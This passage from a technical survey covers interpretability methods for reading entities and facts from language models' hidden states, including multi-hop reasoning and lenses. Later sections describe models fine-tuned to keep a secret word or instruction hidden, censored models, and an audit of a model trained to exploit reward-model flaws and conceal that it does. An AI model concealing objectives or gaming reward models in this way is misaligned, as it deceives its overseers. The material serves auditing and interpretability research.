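A probe that passes these tests shows that a small trained change can bring out a fact the model has stored. The model may still have stored a fact that the probe fails to find, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed with their single-biography models.

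### Two entities on one token, without markers

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) probes for more than one entity at the same position without adding markers or changing the model. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each description had four sentences and implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They took the hidden state at the full stop after each sentence, in layer 45 of 64, and trained a probe to predict the traits of all characters described so far.

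An ordinary linear probe would have to use the same weights for every character. The multi-slot probe has several linear classifiers, called slots, and learns how to combine them for each character. For character e and hidden state h, it computes

α = softmax(Rₑh)

p = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + … + α_K W_K h)

Each matrix W is a classifier for the 15 traits. The routing matrix Rₑ determines how much each classifier contributes when the probe predicts the trait of character e. For example, at a sentence about Bob, the probe can use one classifier for Bob's trait and another for the trait of Alice, the character before him.

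Average accuracy was 29.7% with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 15 traits. These averages cover every combination of a sentence and a character already described. The probe was almost perfect for the current character and did well for the previous one. Accuracy fell for earlier characters, except the first in the list, whose trait the probe could still read much later.

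The probe learned separate slots for the current and previous entities, although its training did not specify this split. The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model represents "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" in largely different directions. A probe trained only on current characters could miss the same trait in the previous character.

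Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the information about the previous entity. They switched to short lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", and copied hidden states from one version of a list into another. When they asked whether anyone in the list was tall, replacing the states at Alice's sentence changed the answer, but replacing those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect, even though information about Alice should be readable there. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character.

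Information in the previous-entity slot can be irrelevant to some answers, but the model did use it for questions about how neighbouring characters were related. When asked who came after Alice, the model relied partly on the information about Alice represented at Bob's sentence. Steering the previous-entity information at Bob's sentence also made the model more likely to report that two neighbours had opposite traits.

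This comparison has a gap, because the probe's accuracy comes from the long descriptions and the tests of use come from the short lists. The successful steering experiment suggests, though, that the short lists produce a similar slot. The limits on the slot's use may also differ between models. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which seem to require one token to hold two relationships, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually interpreted them correctly.

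The multi-slot probe reads hidden states from the unmodified model, so it can show that information about an earlier character was already present. But it covers a fixed set of traits, identifies characters by their order in the list and finds only what the prompt has implied about them. It could not test for stored facts about Marie Curie when the context is a weather report that doesn't mention her. An entity-aware probe can test for those facts, but only by adding her name.

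A probe might also confuse the two slots when the marked name follows a passage about someone else. Suppose the passage describes Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm, and the experimenter adds "Marie Curie" at the end. The state at "Curie" might carry Ulm as information about the previous entity, and the probe could then report Ulm as Curie's birthplace. The experimenter can check for this by using passages about people born in different cities. If the probe's wrong answers for Curie change to match the birthplace of the person in the passage, it is reading facts about the wrong entity.

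## Two-step questions whose middle entity is never named

To complete "The capital of the country where Chopin was born is", a model would normally need to identify Poland, although "Poland" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The question combines two triples:

(Chopin, country of birth, Poland)

(Poland, capital, Warsaw)

Poland is the object of one triple and the subject of the other, so it is the bridge entity. If each relation is a function, with r₁ giving a person's country of birth and r₂ a country's capital, then

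e₁ = r₁(e₀), e₂ = r₂(e₁), and so e₂ = r₂(r₁(e₀))

where e₀ is Chopin, e₁ is Poland and e₂ is Warsaw. Researchers call each step a hop. Asking for the river that flows through that capital adds a third hop and makes Warsaw a second bridge.

A probe trained on explicit names would read the state at "Poland", but this question doesn't contain that word. Experimenters usually read the states at the end of the subject's name, "Chopin", and at the last token of the question, "is".

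A correct answer does not show that the model used the bridge entity. Chopin grew up in Warsaw and its airport is named after him, so a model could learn to connect him to the city without using Poland. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text, to rule out such shortcuts.

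### Looking for the bridge by layer and position

In the simplest account of how a model answers, early layers go from Chopin to Poland and later layers go from Poland to Warsaw, so Poland should become readable at an earlier layer than Warsaw. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this prediction on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of two, three and four hops. They focused mainly on questions where the model answered both the full question and every single-hop question correctly (408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3).

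They read hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself as the reader:

1. The model reads the question, and the experimenter saves the hidden state from one position and layer.
2. The model reads a second prompt, which describes a few entities ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ends with a placeholder. The experimenter puts the saved state in the placeholder's position.
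3. The model continues the text. If it mentions Poland, Poland counts as readable at that position and layer.

The table shows the average earliest layer at which entities became readable in Llama 3, which has 32 layers. The last column gives the share of questions in which the answer became readable before the first bridge, counting only questions where both became readable.

| Length of question | First bridge, read at subject | First bridge, read at last token | Answer, read at last token | Answer before first bridge |
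|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

For two-hop questions, the averages fit the simple account if the experimenter looks for the bridge at the subject. Poland would appear there around layer 5, and Warsaw would appear at the end of the question around layer 10. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge appeared at any token. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They write that two-hop questions do not show it, which is true of the averages, but the order was reversed in more than a third of individual two-hop questions.

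The evidence for an inversion in the averages is not strong. In Llama 3, the gap for four-hop questions was 1.4 layers, and it shrank to 0.2 when the researchers kept only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the questions. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at layer 5.4, although this is based on at most 42 questions.

Patchscopes can also produce false positives. Given a state from an early layer, the model may write almost random text that often mentions well-known countries and cities, and some of these will match the bridge or the answer by chance. Liu and colleagues filtered the texts to reduce this problem, but they could have measured it directly by counting how often wrong names such as "Hungary" or "Budapest" appeared for the Chopin question.

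### A direct route to the answer

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues extend the account by Geva and colleagues, in which early layers recall facts about a subject and later attention extracts the right one. They propose that recall also happens across tokens. By the end of the question, the model has processed "capital", "country" and "Chopin", and these words together may bring up Warsaw before the model has clearly identified Poland. Late attention layers then extract the answer from the recalled information.

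The probability of the right answer is then a sum over routes. Leaving out the minor ones,

P(Warsaw) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(Poland | Chopin, birth country) × P(Warsaw | Poland, capital) + P(direct) × P(Warsaw | direct)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model takes the stepwise route with probability 0.7 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, while it takes the direct route with probability 0.3 and succeeds half the time. For two hops, the stepwise route contributes 0.45 to the probability of a correct answer and the direct route contributes 0.15. For four hops, the stepwise contribution falls to 0.29 because every extra hop can fail, so the direct route accounts for a larger share of correct answers.

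Liu and colleagues tested whether early recall at the end of the question affects the answer. They reversed causal tracing by copying one hidden state from a run with noise on the subject's name into a normal run, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

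The two kinds of evidence therefore come from different models. Llama 3 shows the inversion most clearly, but GPT-J depends more on early states at the end of the question. Warsaw may be readable early in Llama 3 without the model relying on it much. Liu and colleagues compare the early signal to intuition but say this interpretation is still a hypothesis. They also don't describe a filter like the one Yang and colleagues used, so some of the early answers may be learned associations like the one between Chopin and Warsaw.

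### Why two known facts may not combine

Even when Llama 3 answered both single-hop questions correctly, it got 41% of the two-hop questions wrong. For three and four hops, it got 59% wrong. Later entities were harder to read in the early layers when the model failed, and at the last token the right answer was often hard to distinguish from the bridge entities.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch to find out why this happens. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 random facts, and wrote each two-hop question as three tokens, equivalent to "Chopin", "birth country" and "capital". The model learned every fact individually, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of the facts.

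| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | over 80% |
| Practised | Not practised | near 0% |
| Not practised | Not practised | near 0% |

The logit lens showed the steps in the expected order. In the example, "Poland" had a high probability at the "birth country" token by layer 5, and the probability of "Warsaw" rose at the "capital" token in later layers.

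That order emerged only with training. Early on, when the model had memorised the training questions but could not answer new ones, the answer became readable before the bridge had clearly formed. In this model, an inversion therefore indicated memorised answers. The same could be true of some inversions in Llama 3, but its training data is not controlled in this way.

The second fact matters more because of where the model stores it. When the model reads "Poland" and "capital" in a single-hop question, the lower layers retrieve Warsaw, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In the Chopin question, Poland is not available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to retrieve its capital. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared in two-hop questions during training. If the capital of Poland was not one of those facts, it is stored only in the lower layers, which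 have already run by the time the model identifies Poland.

Three further experiments support this explanation:

- For single-hop questions, a linear map could predict the final layer's state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, so the upper layers were doing little more than a simple conversion. The map was much less accurate for two-hop questions.
- Blocking attention from the last relation token to the token before it in layers 6 to 8 barely affected single-hop answers, but it reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero.
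- The researchers gave the upper layers extra training on the unpractised facts, supplying each entity and relation as hidden states. Accuracy on the questions that had failed rose substantially, although this extra training on the unpractised facts included no two-hop questions that used them.

Larger models have similar difficulties. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This fits the explanation above if the models' original training had already involved using the real facts in longer inferences.

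*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (November 2026), a later paper in the same series as the synthetic-biography study, reports that models trained on ordinary text recalled 99.1% to 100% of birth years when asked directly. When the question required going through another person, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over random guessing. Context can therefore disrupt two-step recall even if it supplies no competing answer.

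Some commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

### What repeating layers changes

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. If the first pass produces Poland as the middle entity, the second can look up its capital with the same weights that would process the word "Poland" in a question, so the model needs to store the fact only once.

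Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four. Accuracy rose from near zero to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised, and to 84% when both were. On natural-language questions written from Wikidata facts, the looped model scored 79% and 66% in the same two cases. Its state for a bridge entity at layer 5 came to resemble its state for the entity's name at layer 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about zero in the ordinary model.

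Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, studied much longer chains in a model that repeats a block of four layers six times and has learned facts about 200 invented entities. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, but none of the entities in between. Trained probes could read these bridge entities in chain order, each at the relation token that produces it. For example, Poland would be readable at "birth country".

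They then tested whether the model uses these bridges. In ten-hop chains, they replaced the part of a bridge's hidden state that identifies the entity with the same part from another chain. If the model uses this state, replacing Poland with Hungary, for example, should change the final answer from Warsaw to Budapest. When they made the replacement between the second and fifth passes, the answer changed as predicted in 79% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% to 21% for random changes of the same size. When the replacement came from a chain that reached the same entity by another path, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases.

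The order of the chain was clear, but the model did not take exactly one hop per pass. Replacing a bridge usually changed the next two entities after one more pass, and sometimes a third.

Training also affects when a fact becomes readable. In a separate experiment with invented biographies, Massoli and colleagues trained models to answer only after the last of eight passes. Models trained on 20,000 people reached 95% of their final readability after 3.9 passes, but those trained on 100,000 people needed 6.7. When the researchers instead trained models to answer after every pass and added a small adjustment specific to each pass before the output layer, nearly everything was readable after the first pass. The layer at which a probe finds a fact therefore doesn't reliably show where the model stores it.

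Looping might also explain a recent improvement in commercial models. An informal test, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, used 24 prompts and told the models not to write out any reasoning. It estimates that GPT-6 Astra can handle four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. For one question, a model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%. The author suspects that Astra's looped design is responsible, but the test examined only the models' answers, so it cannot rule out other differences between them as the cause.

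### Reading names longer than one token

The logit lens shows only single tokens, but the names of many bridge entities span several. If the bridge were New Zealand, its first token might be "New", which could also be the start of "New York".

Morand and colleagues' Entity Lens can produce full names. The experimenter inserts a hidden state at the model's input, next to a trained vector that acts as an instruction to write the entity's name. The model itself stays unchanged. This method recovered up to 65% of explicit names from their last tokens.

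The method can also show an entity that the text describes without naming. Morand and colleagues applied it to the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2, which has 32 layers. At "Lights", the method produced "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layers 26 and 32. At "landmark", it produced "Eiffel Tower" at the last layer. At the last layer, the logit lens at "Lights" gave only "is", a plausible next word.

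This is one example, not a measured success rate. "City of Lights" is also a common nickname for Paris, so the model can identify the city more easily than it can get from Chopin to Poland.

The Entity Lens cannot indicate that a state contains no entity. At the input layer, it turned the word "The" into "U.S. News & World Report". It also gives only one name per state, so if a state contains both Chopin and Poland, the experimenter may see only Chopin.

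### Entities that the logit lens misses

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, measured how often the logit lens fails to show a correct answer before the last layer. Gao checked whether the first token of the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any intermediate layer, using 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The token never made the top ten for 26.8% of answers in Mistral 7B, 85.9% in Qwen2.5 7B and 93.4% in Pythia 6.9B. In Qwen, 64.7% of answers were still missing from the top 100.

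Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly in the final layers. The data does not fully support this, because the measure does not distinguish answers that appear only at the last layer from answers that never appear. Qwen chose the correct answer on only about 22% of the questions, so in many cases it may not have favoured that answer at any layer. An answer's first token can also be uninformative, such as "The".

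The results also vary with the task and the training. When Qwen labeled the sentiment of sentences, only 0.5% of correct labels were missing from the intermediate layers, so the logit lens can work well on those layers. For the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, 37.3% of the correct TruthfulQA answers were missing, less than half the figure for the original model.

These figures concern answers, which the model is preparing to write. A bridge is harder to find with the logit lens, because the model can use Poland without giving "Poland" a high score as the next word. When Massoli and colleagues applied their looped models' own output layer at the answer position after each pass, the top token was the starting entity or an early bridge in at most 6.7% of chains. Their trained probes could read many of the same bridges, but at other positions, so an experimenter can miss a bridge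 by choosing the wrong position as well as the wrong decoding method.

The tuned lens, which adds a trained adjustment for each layer, may not solve the problem. In Gao's test it missed 85.7% of answers in Qwen, almost the same share as the logit lens. It is trained to match the model's final output, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that it therefore tends to skip unstated intermediate steps and show the final answer. For the Chopin question, it might show Warsaw at a layer where the model is still working with Poland.

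A newer method, the Jacobian lens, looks for words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write at any later point, not just next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it with a matrix for each layer l,

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

which measures how a small change to the state at position t affects the last layer's states at that position and later ones. The average covers many positions and 1,000 prompts. The experimenter multiplies a hidden state by J(l) before applying the output layer. This makes more of the earlier layers readable, but roughly the first third of the network still gives mostly noise, and the basic version can show only single tokens.

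Searching more layers also reduces the risk of missing a bridge. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts a bridge as present if the tuned lens finds it at any layer, because the best layer differs between questions and models. But every extra layer adds a chance of an accidental match. *Silent Dissent* (2026) corrects for such matches when it reads bridges with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. It counts how often the bridge appears among the top 100 tokens and subtracts the rate for an unrelated control entity. If "Poland" appeared in 30% of readings for the Chopin question and "Hungary" in 28%, the experimenter would have little evidence that the model had identified Chopin's country.

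## Models trained to keep a word secret

When a method finds "Poland" in the hidden states for the Chopin question, the experimenter has no separate record of what the model was computing to compare with that result. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a secret, training a model to use it without saying it, and testing whether a method can recover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did this with a guessing game in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*.

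### A secret the model has to infer

In the board game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to play this role, making 20 models that each had a different secret word, a single-token noun such as "moon" or "smile". They gave the word to a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote training conversations where the assistant gave hints and the user asked for more or guessed wrongly. The researchers checked that no conversation contained the word or its variants, and they also kept the word out of the test prompts.

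Gemma had already learned the word "moon", and much about the moon, in pretraining. Fine-tuning added only the connection between the game and this word. The hints in the training conversations drew on word origins, nature, myths and figures of speech, and the simplest thing they had in common was the moon. Changing the weights so that the model activates its existing representation of the moon whenever it has to give a hint therefore improves its predictions in all the conversations at once. The trained model produced new hints, such as "a solitary traveler in the night sky".

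If an ordinary model answers a question wrongly, it may lack the fact or only fail to express it. Here the researchers know the right answer, and the hints show that the model can use it, so if a method doesn't find the word, the method is at fault. The test is fair only if the method doesn't use the answer, and in this experiment the method did use it to some extent.

### Reading the word from the hidden states

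One method uses the logit lens at layer 32 of Gemma's 42 layers:

1. The model replies to a request such as "Give me a hint!"
2. At every token of the reply, the logit lens gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
3. The experimenter averages each token's probability over the whole reply.
4. Tokens that appear in the reply drop out, because the model does not say its secret.
5. The remaining token with the highest average is the guess. In a looser version, the top five tokens are all guesses.

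For a reply of n tokens, the score of a word w is

score(w) = (1/n) Σₜ P₃₂(w | t)

where P₃₂(w | t) is the probability of w at token t. In the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" peaked between layers 30 and 37, often at tokens such as "a" or "the", where a noun could come next. If "smile" had a probability of 0.6 at two of 40 tokens and almost zero elsewhere, its average would be only 0.03, but it would still be the guess if no other unspoken word had a higher average.

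The other method uses a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, also at layer 32. The experimenter averages each feature's activation over the reply and ranks the features. Features don't come labeled with words, so Cywiński and colleagues first matched features to the 20 secret words by hand. Feature 9936, for example, stood for "smile". A guess was right if the top feature, or one of the top five, matched the model's word.

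Knowing the secrets influenced both methods. The researchers chose layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, and they matched features only to words they had picked themselves. Someone who did not know the secret could still use the logit lens in the same way, but would have to work out what each top feature meant.

### Internal readings compared with questions

The internal methods used each model's replies to ten requests for a hint. The table gives three success rates across the 20 models.

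| Method | At least one success in ten attempts | Most frequent guess correct | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Completing a begun reply, before any hints | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Completing a begun reply, after three hints | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
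| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 10% | 35% |

Cywiński and colleagues consider the first column the most important, because a person could check a short list of candidates. But five guesses from each of ten replies can produce 50 candidates, so the logit lens's 75% is not comparable with the single-guess results. With one guess per reply, both internal methods found the word in 35% of models, twice the rate of the trick questions.

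Another language model that only read the hints did much better. This guesser was Gemma 3 12B according to the main text, but Gemini 2.5 Flash according to the appendix. Cywiński and colleagues give the result little weight, because a model concealing an objective would not give clues to it.

Having the model complete a partly written reply worked much better after three hints, which the researchers attribute to "warming up" the model. However, those hints were in the context, so even the original Gemma might have worked out the word from them. The internal readings have the same problem. A hidden state late in a reply about the night sky could contain "moon" because the reply describes the moon, whether or not the model was trained to keep that word secret.

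### Three kinds of secret and an auditor

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models and had a smaller model, the auditor, guess each secret.

| Family | Secret | Where the internal methods read | Auditor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | "gold", "moon" or "flag" | Layer 32, tokens that open the assistant's turn | One guess at the word |
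| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Layer 23, first-person pronouns in the user's message | Choose one of two |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Layer 50, the encoded text | Five guesses at the instruction |

Only the first two families store their secrets in the weights. The gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, learned from questions such as how much iron the user needs each day. The "female" model answered 18 mg for most adult women and the "male" model 8 mg, but both denied knowing the user's gender. The side-constraint model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, tests contextual knowledge, because its prompt contains the secret in a form that people can't easily read.

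The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. They asked the Taboo models, for example, to think of any word and give a hint about it. All three families did about as well on these tests as the original models did with the secret written in the prompt.

The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. In each trial, it saw one message and reply, along with the output of one method. The baseline auditor saw only the message and reply.

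The new position for reading the Taboo models gives stronger evidence because the tokens that open the assistant's turn come before the reply, so the causal mask prevents their hidden states from reflecting the hints. If "moon" is readable there after a message that says only "Hint me", it must come from the weights. The researchers also took the same readings from the original models. Those readings did not help the auditor, except slightly for the side constraint, where Llama could already decode some of the instructions.

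They also replaced the hand-made match between features and words. Each sparse autoencoder feature now received the score

score = average activation × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000, with an average activation of 2, scores 13.8. A feature that is active on half of all tokens scores only 6.9, even with an activation of 10. The auditor then received either descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to them.

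When the message was ordinary, such as a request for a hint or for advice on posture, the logit lens and the autoencoder improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The lens's tokens helped more than the autoencoder's descriptions, which were often too broad. When the message asked for the secret directly, the internal methods still beat the baseline but were less effective. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without using its secret, so the secret appears in the hidden states for only some replies.

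Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did better on direct requests. The best ones supplied the beginning of the model's reply or of the user's next message and had the model continue it. They succeeded more than 90% of the time in the gender and side-constraint families. Results could depend heavily on wording; in preliminary tests of ten openings on the gender models, success ranged from 45% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding noise to the hidden states, sampling more randomly and filling the prompt with examples of disclosed secrets achieved little.

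An early summary of the study ranked the internal methods first for one family of models, Taboo, while the revised abstract ranks methods based on continuing text first for all three families. In the revised paper, the ordinary versions of these methods still did worse on the Taboo models, but a version adapted to ask for the word in another language did much better. The new ranking therefore seems to depend on adapting the method to the model. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning suppressed the English token "gold" in the output but not its translations, which would mean the model had stored a concept rather than just a string of letters.

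### Explanations that name something the text does not

A list of tokens suits a one-word secret, but a concealed objective may need a sentence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that turns a hidden state into a written explanation. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

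- The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation z.
- The reconstructor reads z and produces a vector R(z), which should be as close as possible to h.

Before the main training, both models learn from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the explanations can become gibberish. Training then reduces the squared distance ‖h − R(z)‖². The measure of success is

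variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always reconstructing h̄ would give 0 and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The explanations contain many false statements about the text. One explanation wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. This is the Korean title of the annals of the Joseon dynasty, so the model under study may have retrieved it from stored knowledge while processing the passage. But the verbalizer is a language model with much the same stored knowledge, and it may have added the title itself.

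To learn which claims to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 with the original texts. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several of the last ten tokens. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

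These checks test whether the text mentions something, not whether the hidden state represents it. If Claude recalled the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* without reading the title, the comparison would count a correct reading of its hidden state as an invention. The deletion test comes closer to measuring what the hidden state represents, because the reconstruction has to match that state. False claims related to the text contributed more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, so some may describe things the model had recalled, but they could also have helped only by conveying the right theme.

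Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence in particular cases. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation and adjusted the rhymes to match. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's hidden state. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the model had represented the rabbit before writing the word.

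In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not, which could explain the behaviour.

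An audit of a model with a hidden objective shows how hard it is to separate the two possibilities. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. They then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. The autoencoder had not been trained on these documents, but some of its explanations named the Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question. An auditing agent could use these explanations to find the cause of the behaviour without seeing the model's training data.

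That makes the method useful for auditing, but it does not show where the name came from. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained the Oxford study. A possible control is to give the same verbalizer hidden states from a Haiku model that had never seen the documents. If the verbalizer still named the study, the name would be coming from the verbalizer itself.

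### Whether an implanted secret resembles a learned fact

A Taboo model stores its secret word in its weights and uses it without reading it in the prompt, as it does with facts from pretraining. But it learns the secret in an unusual way. In the larger study, training a Taboo model took about ten minutes, and every hint in the game conversations was about the same word. In pretraining, the capital of Poland is one of a vast number of facts the model learns, and only some of the text depends on it.

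This difference can make a secret unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, including six Taboo models. The researchers gave each model and its original version 10,000 samples of unrelated text, then averaged the differences between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. For token position j, with the fine-tuned state written as h′,

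δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Decoding these differences into words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, decoding gave "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. An agent that could see such results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

A narrowly trained model may therefore show traces of its secret even when it reads unrelated text. There is no reason to expect a similar trace of Warsaw when an ordinary model reads about plant cells. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this effect, though it sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to learn. The larger secret-keeping study had taken this precaution with its Taboo and gender models, using ten unrelated examples for every example that taught the secret. The paper on the first Taboo experiment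 describes no such step, so the larger study's results are more convincing, but other artefacts of narrow training could remain.

A more realistic test uses facts that a model learned in pretraining and that its developer later trained it not to state. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Chinese models from the Qwen3 family 90 questions that often produced false answers, on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they must have stored at least some of the facts. Black-box methods again brought out more of these facts, as did further training on honest answers about unrelated topics, but no method eliminated false answers.

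The models were also good at judging whether their own answers were false, nearly as good as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements had similar accuracy and took less compute to run. This supports using hidden states to detect suppressed knowledge in models not trained for the experiment. But detecting a false answer is easier than recovering the missing fact, and the researchers did not know exactly which facts Qwen had learned. Their list of more than 1,500 true facts came from another model, GPT-4.1-mini, so if no method could recover a fact, Qwen may never have stored it.

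## Telling recalled answers from copied ones: the withheld-entity experiments

Casademunt and colleagues could attribute censored models' true answers to the weights because the questions did not supply those answers. Many prompts do supply possible answers, for example when a chatbot receives documents along with a question. Source attribution means determining whether a model recalled its answer from its weights or copied it from the prompt. Researchers have trained probes for this task on prompts that contradict what the model has stored, and on prompts where only one of these two sources has the answer.

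### Probes trained on contradictions

Tighidet and colleagues used substitution conflicts, such as "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". They labeled this example parametric if the model answered "Warsaw" and contextual if it answered "London". Classifiers then predicted the label from hidden states at the subject, relation and object tokens, with up to 87% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B.

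Boer and colleagues object that this design confuses the source of an answer with the way a model settles a conflict. In the London prompt, the document and the weights supply different answers, and the model has to favour one. A classifier could do well by detecting how firmly the model has stored the fact. If Poland's capital is stored firmly and an obscure footballer's birthplace weakly, the model will often answer "Warsaw" despite the document, but will often copy the birthplace the document gives. The classifier would then be predicting how the conflict is settled, and might fail on an ordinary prompt, where the document and the weights don't disagree. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only conflicts.

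### Withholding the entity

To avoid conflicts, Boer and colleagues built a dataset called AttriWiki, in which each prompt should leave the model with only one source for the answer. They made it from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, in five steps:

1. **Choosing entities.** A program finds the names in each passage and drops any that closely resemble the page's title. GPT-4o-mini then picks up to three, leaving out quantities and precise dates and mixing famous names with obscure ones.
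2. **Testing knowledge.** The model under study tries to name each entity in three ways: by finishing a dialogue in which one speaker describes it, by answering a question, and by continuing the passage from just before the name first appears. One success is enough to class the entity as known.
3. **Rewriting the passage.** If the entity is known, GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of it, including nicknames and abbreviations, and repairs the grammar. If it is unknown, the name stays and GPT-4o-mini deletes a different entity, so that signs of editing don't give the label away.
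4. **Adding a cue.** The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named".
5. **Recording hidden states.** The model completes the sentence, and the researchers save its hidden states from every layer at two positions in the answer.

If a model has stored facts about Mary Shelley, its passage about *Frankenstein* leaves out her name, so the model has to recall it. If it has none about the founder of a village, the passage includes the founder's name, and the model has to copy it. The procedure produced 24,336 to 27,244 examples per model for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Recalled answers outnumbered copied ones by about five to three for Llama and three to two for Mistral, and the two were about equal for Qwen.

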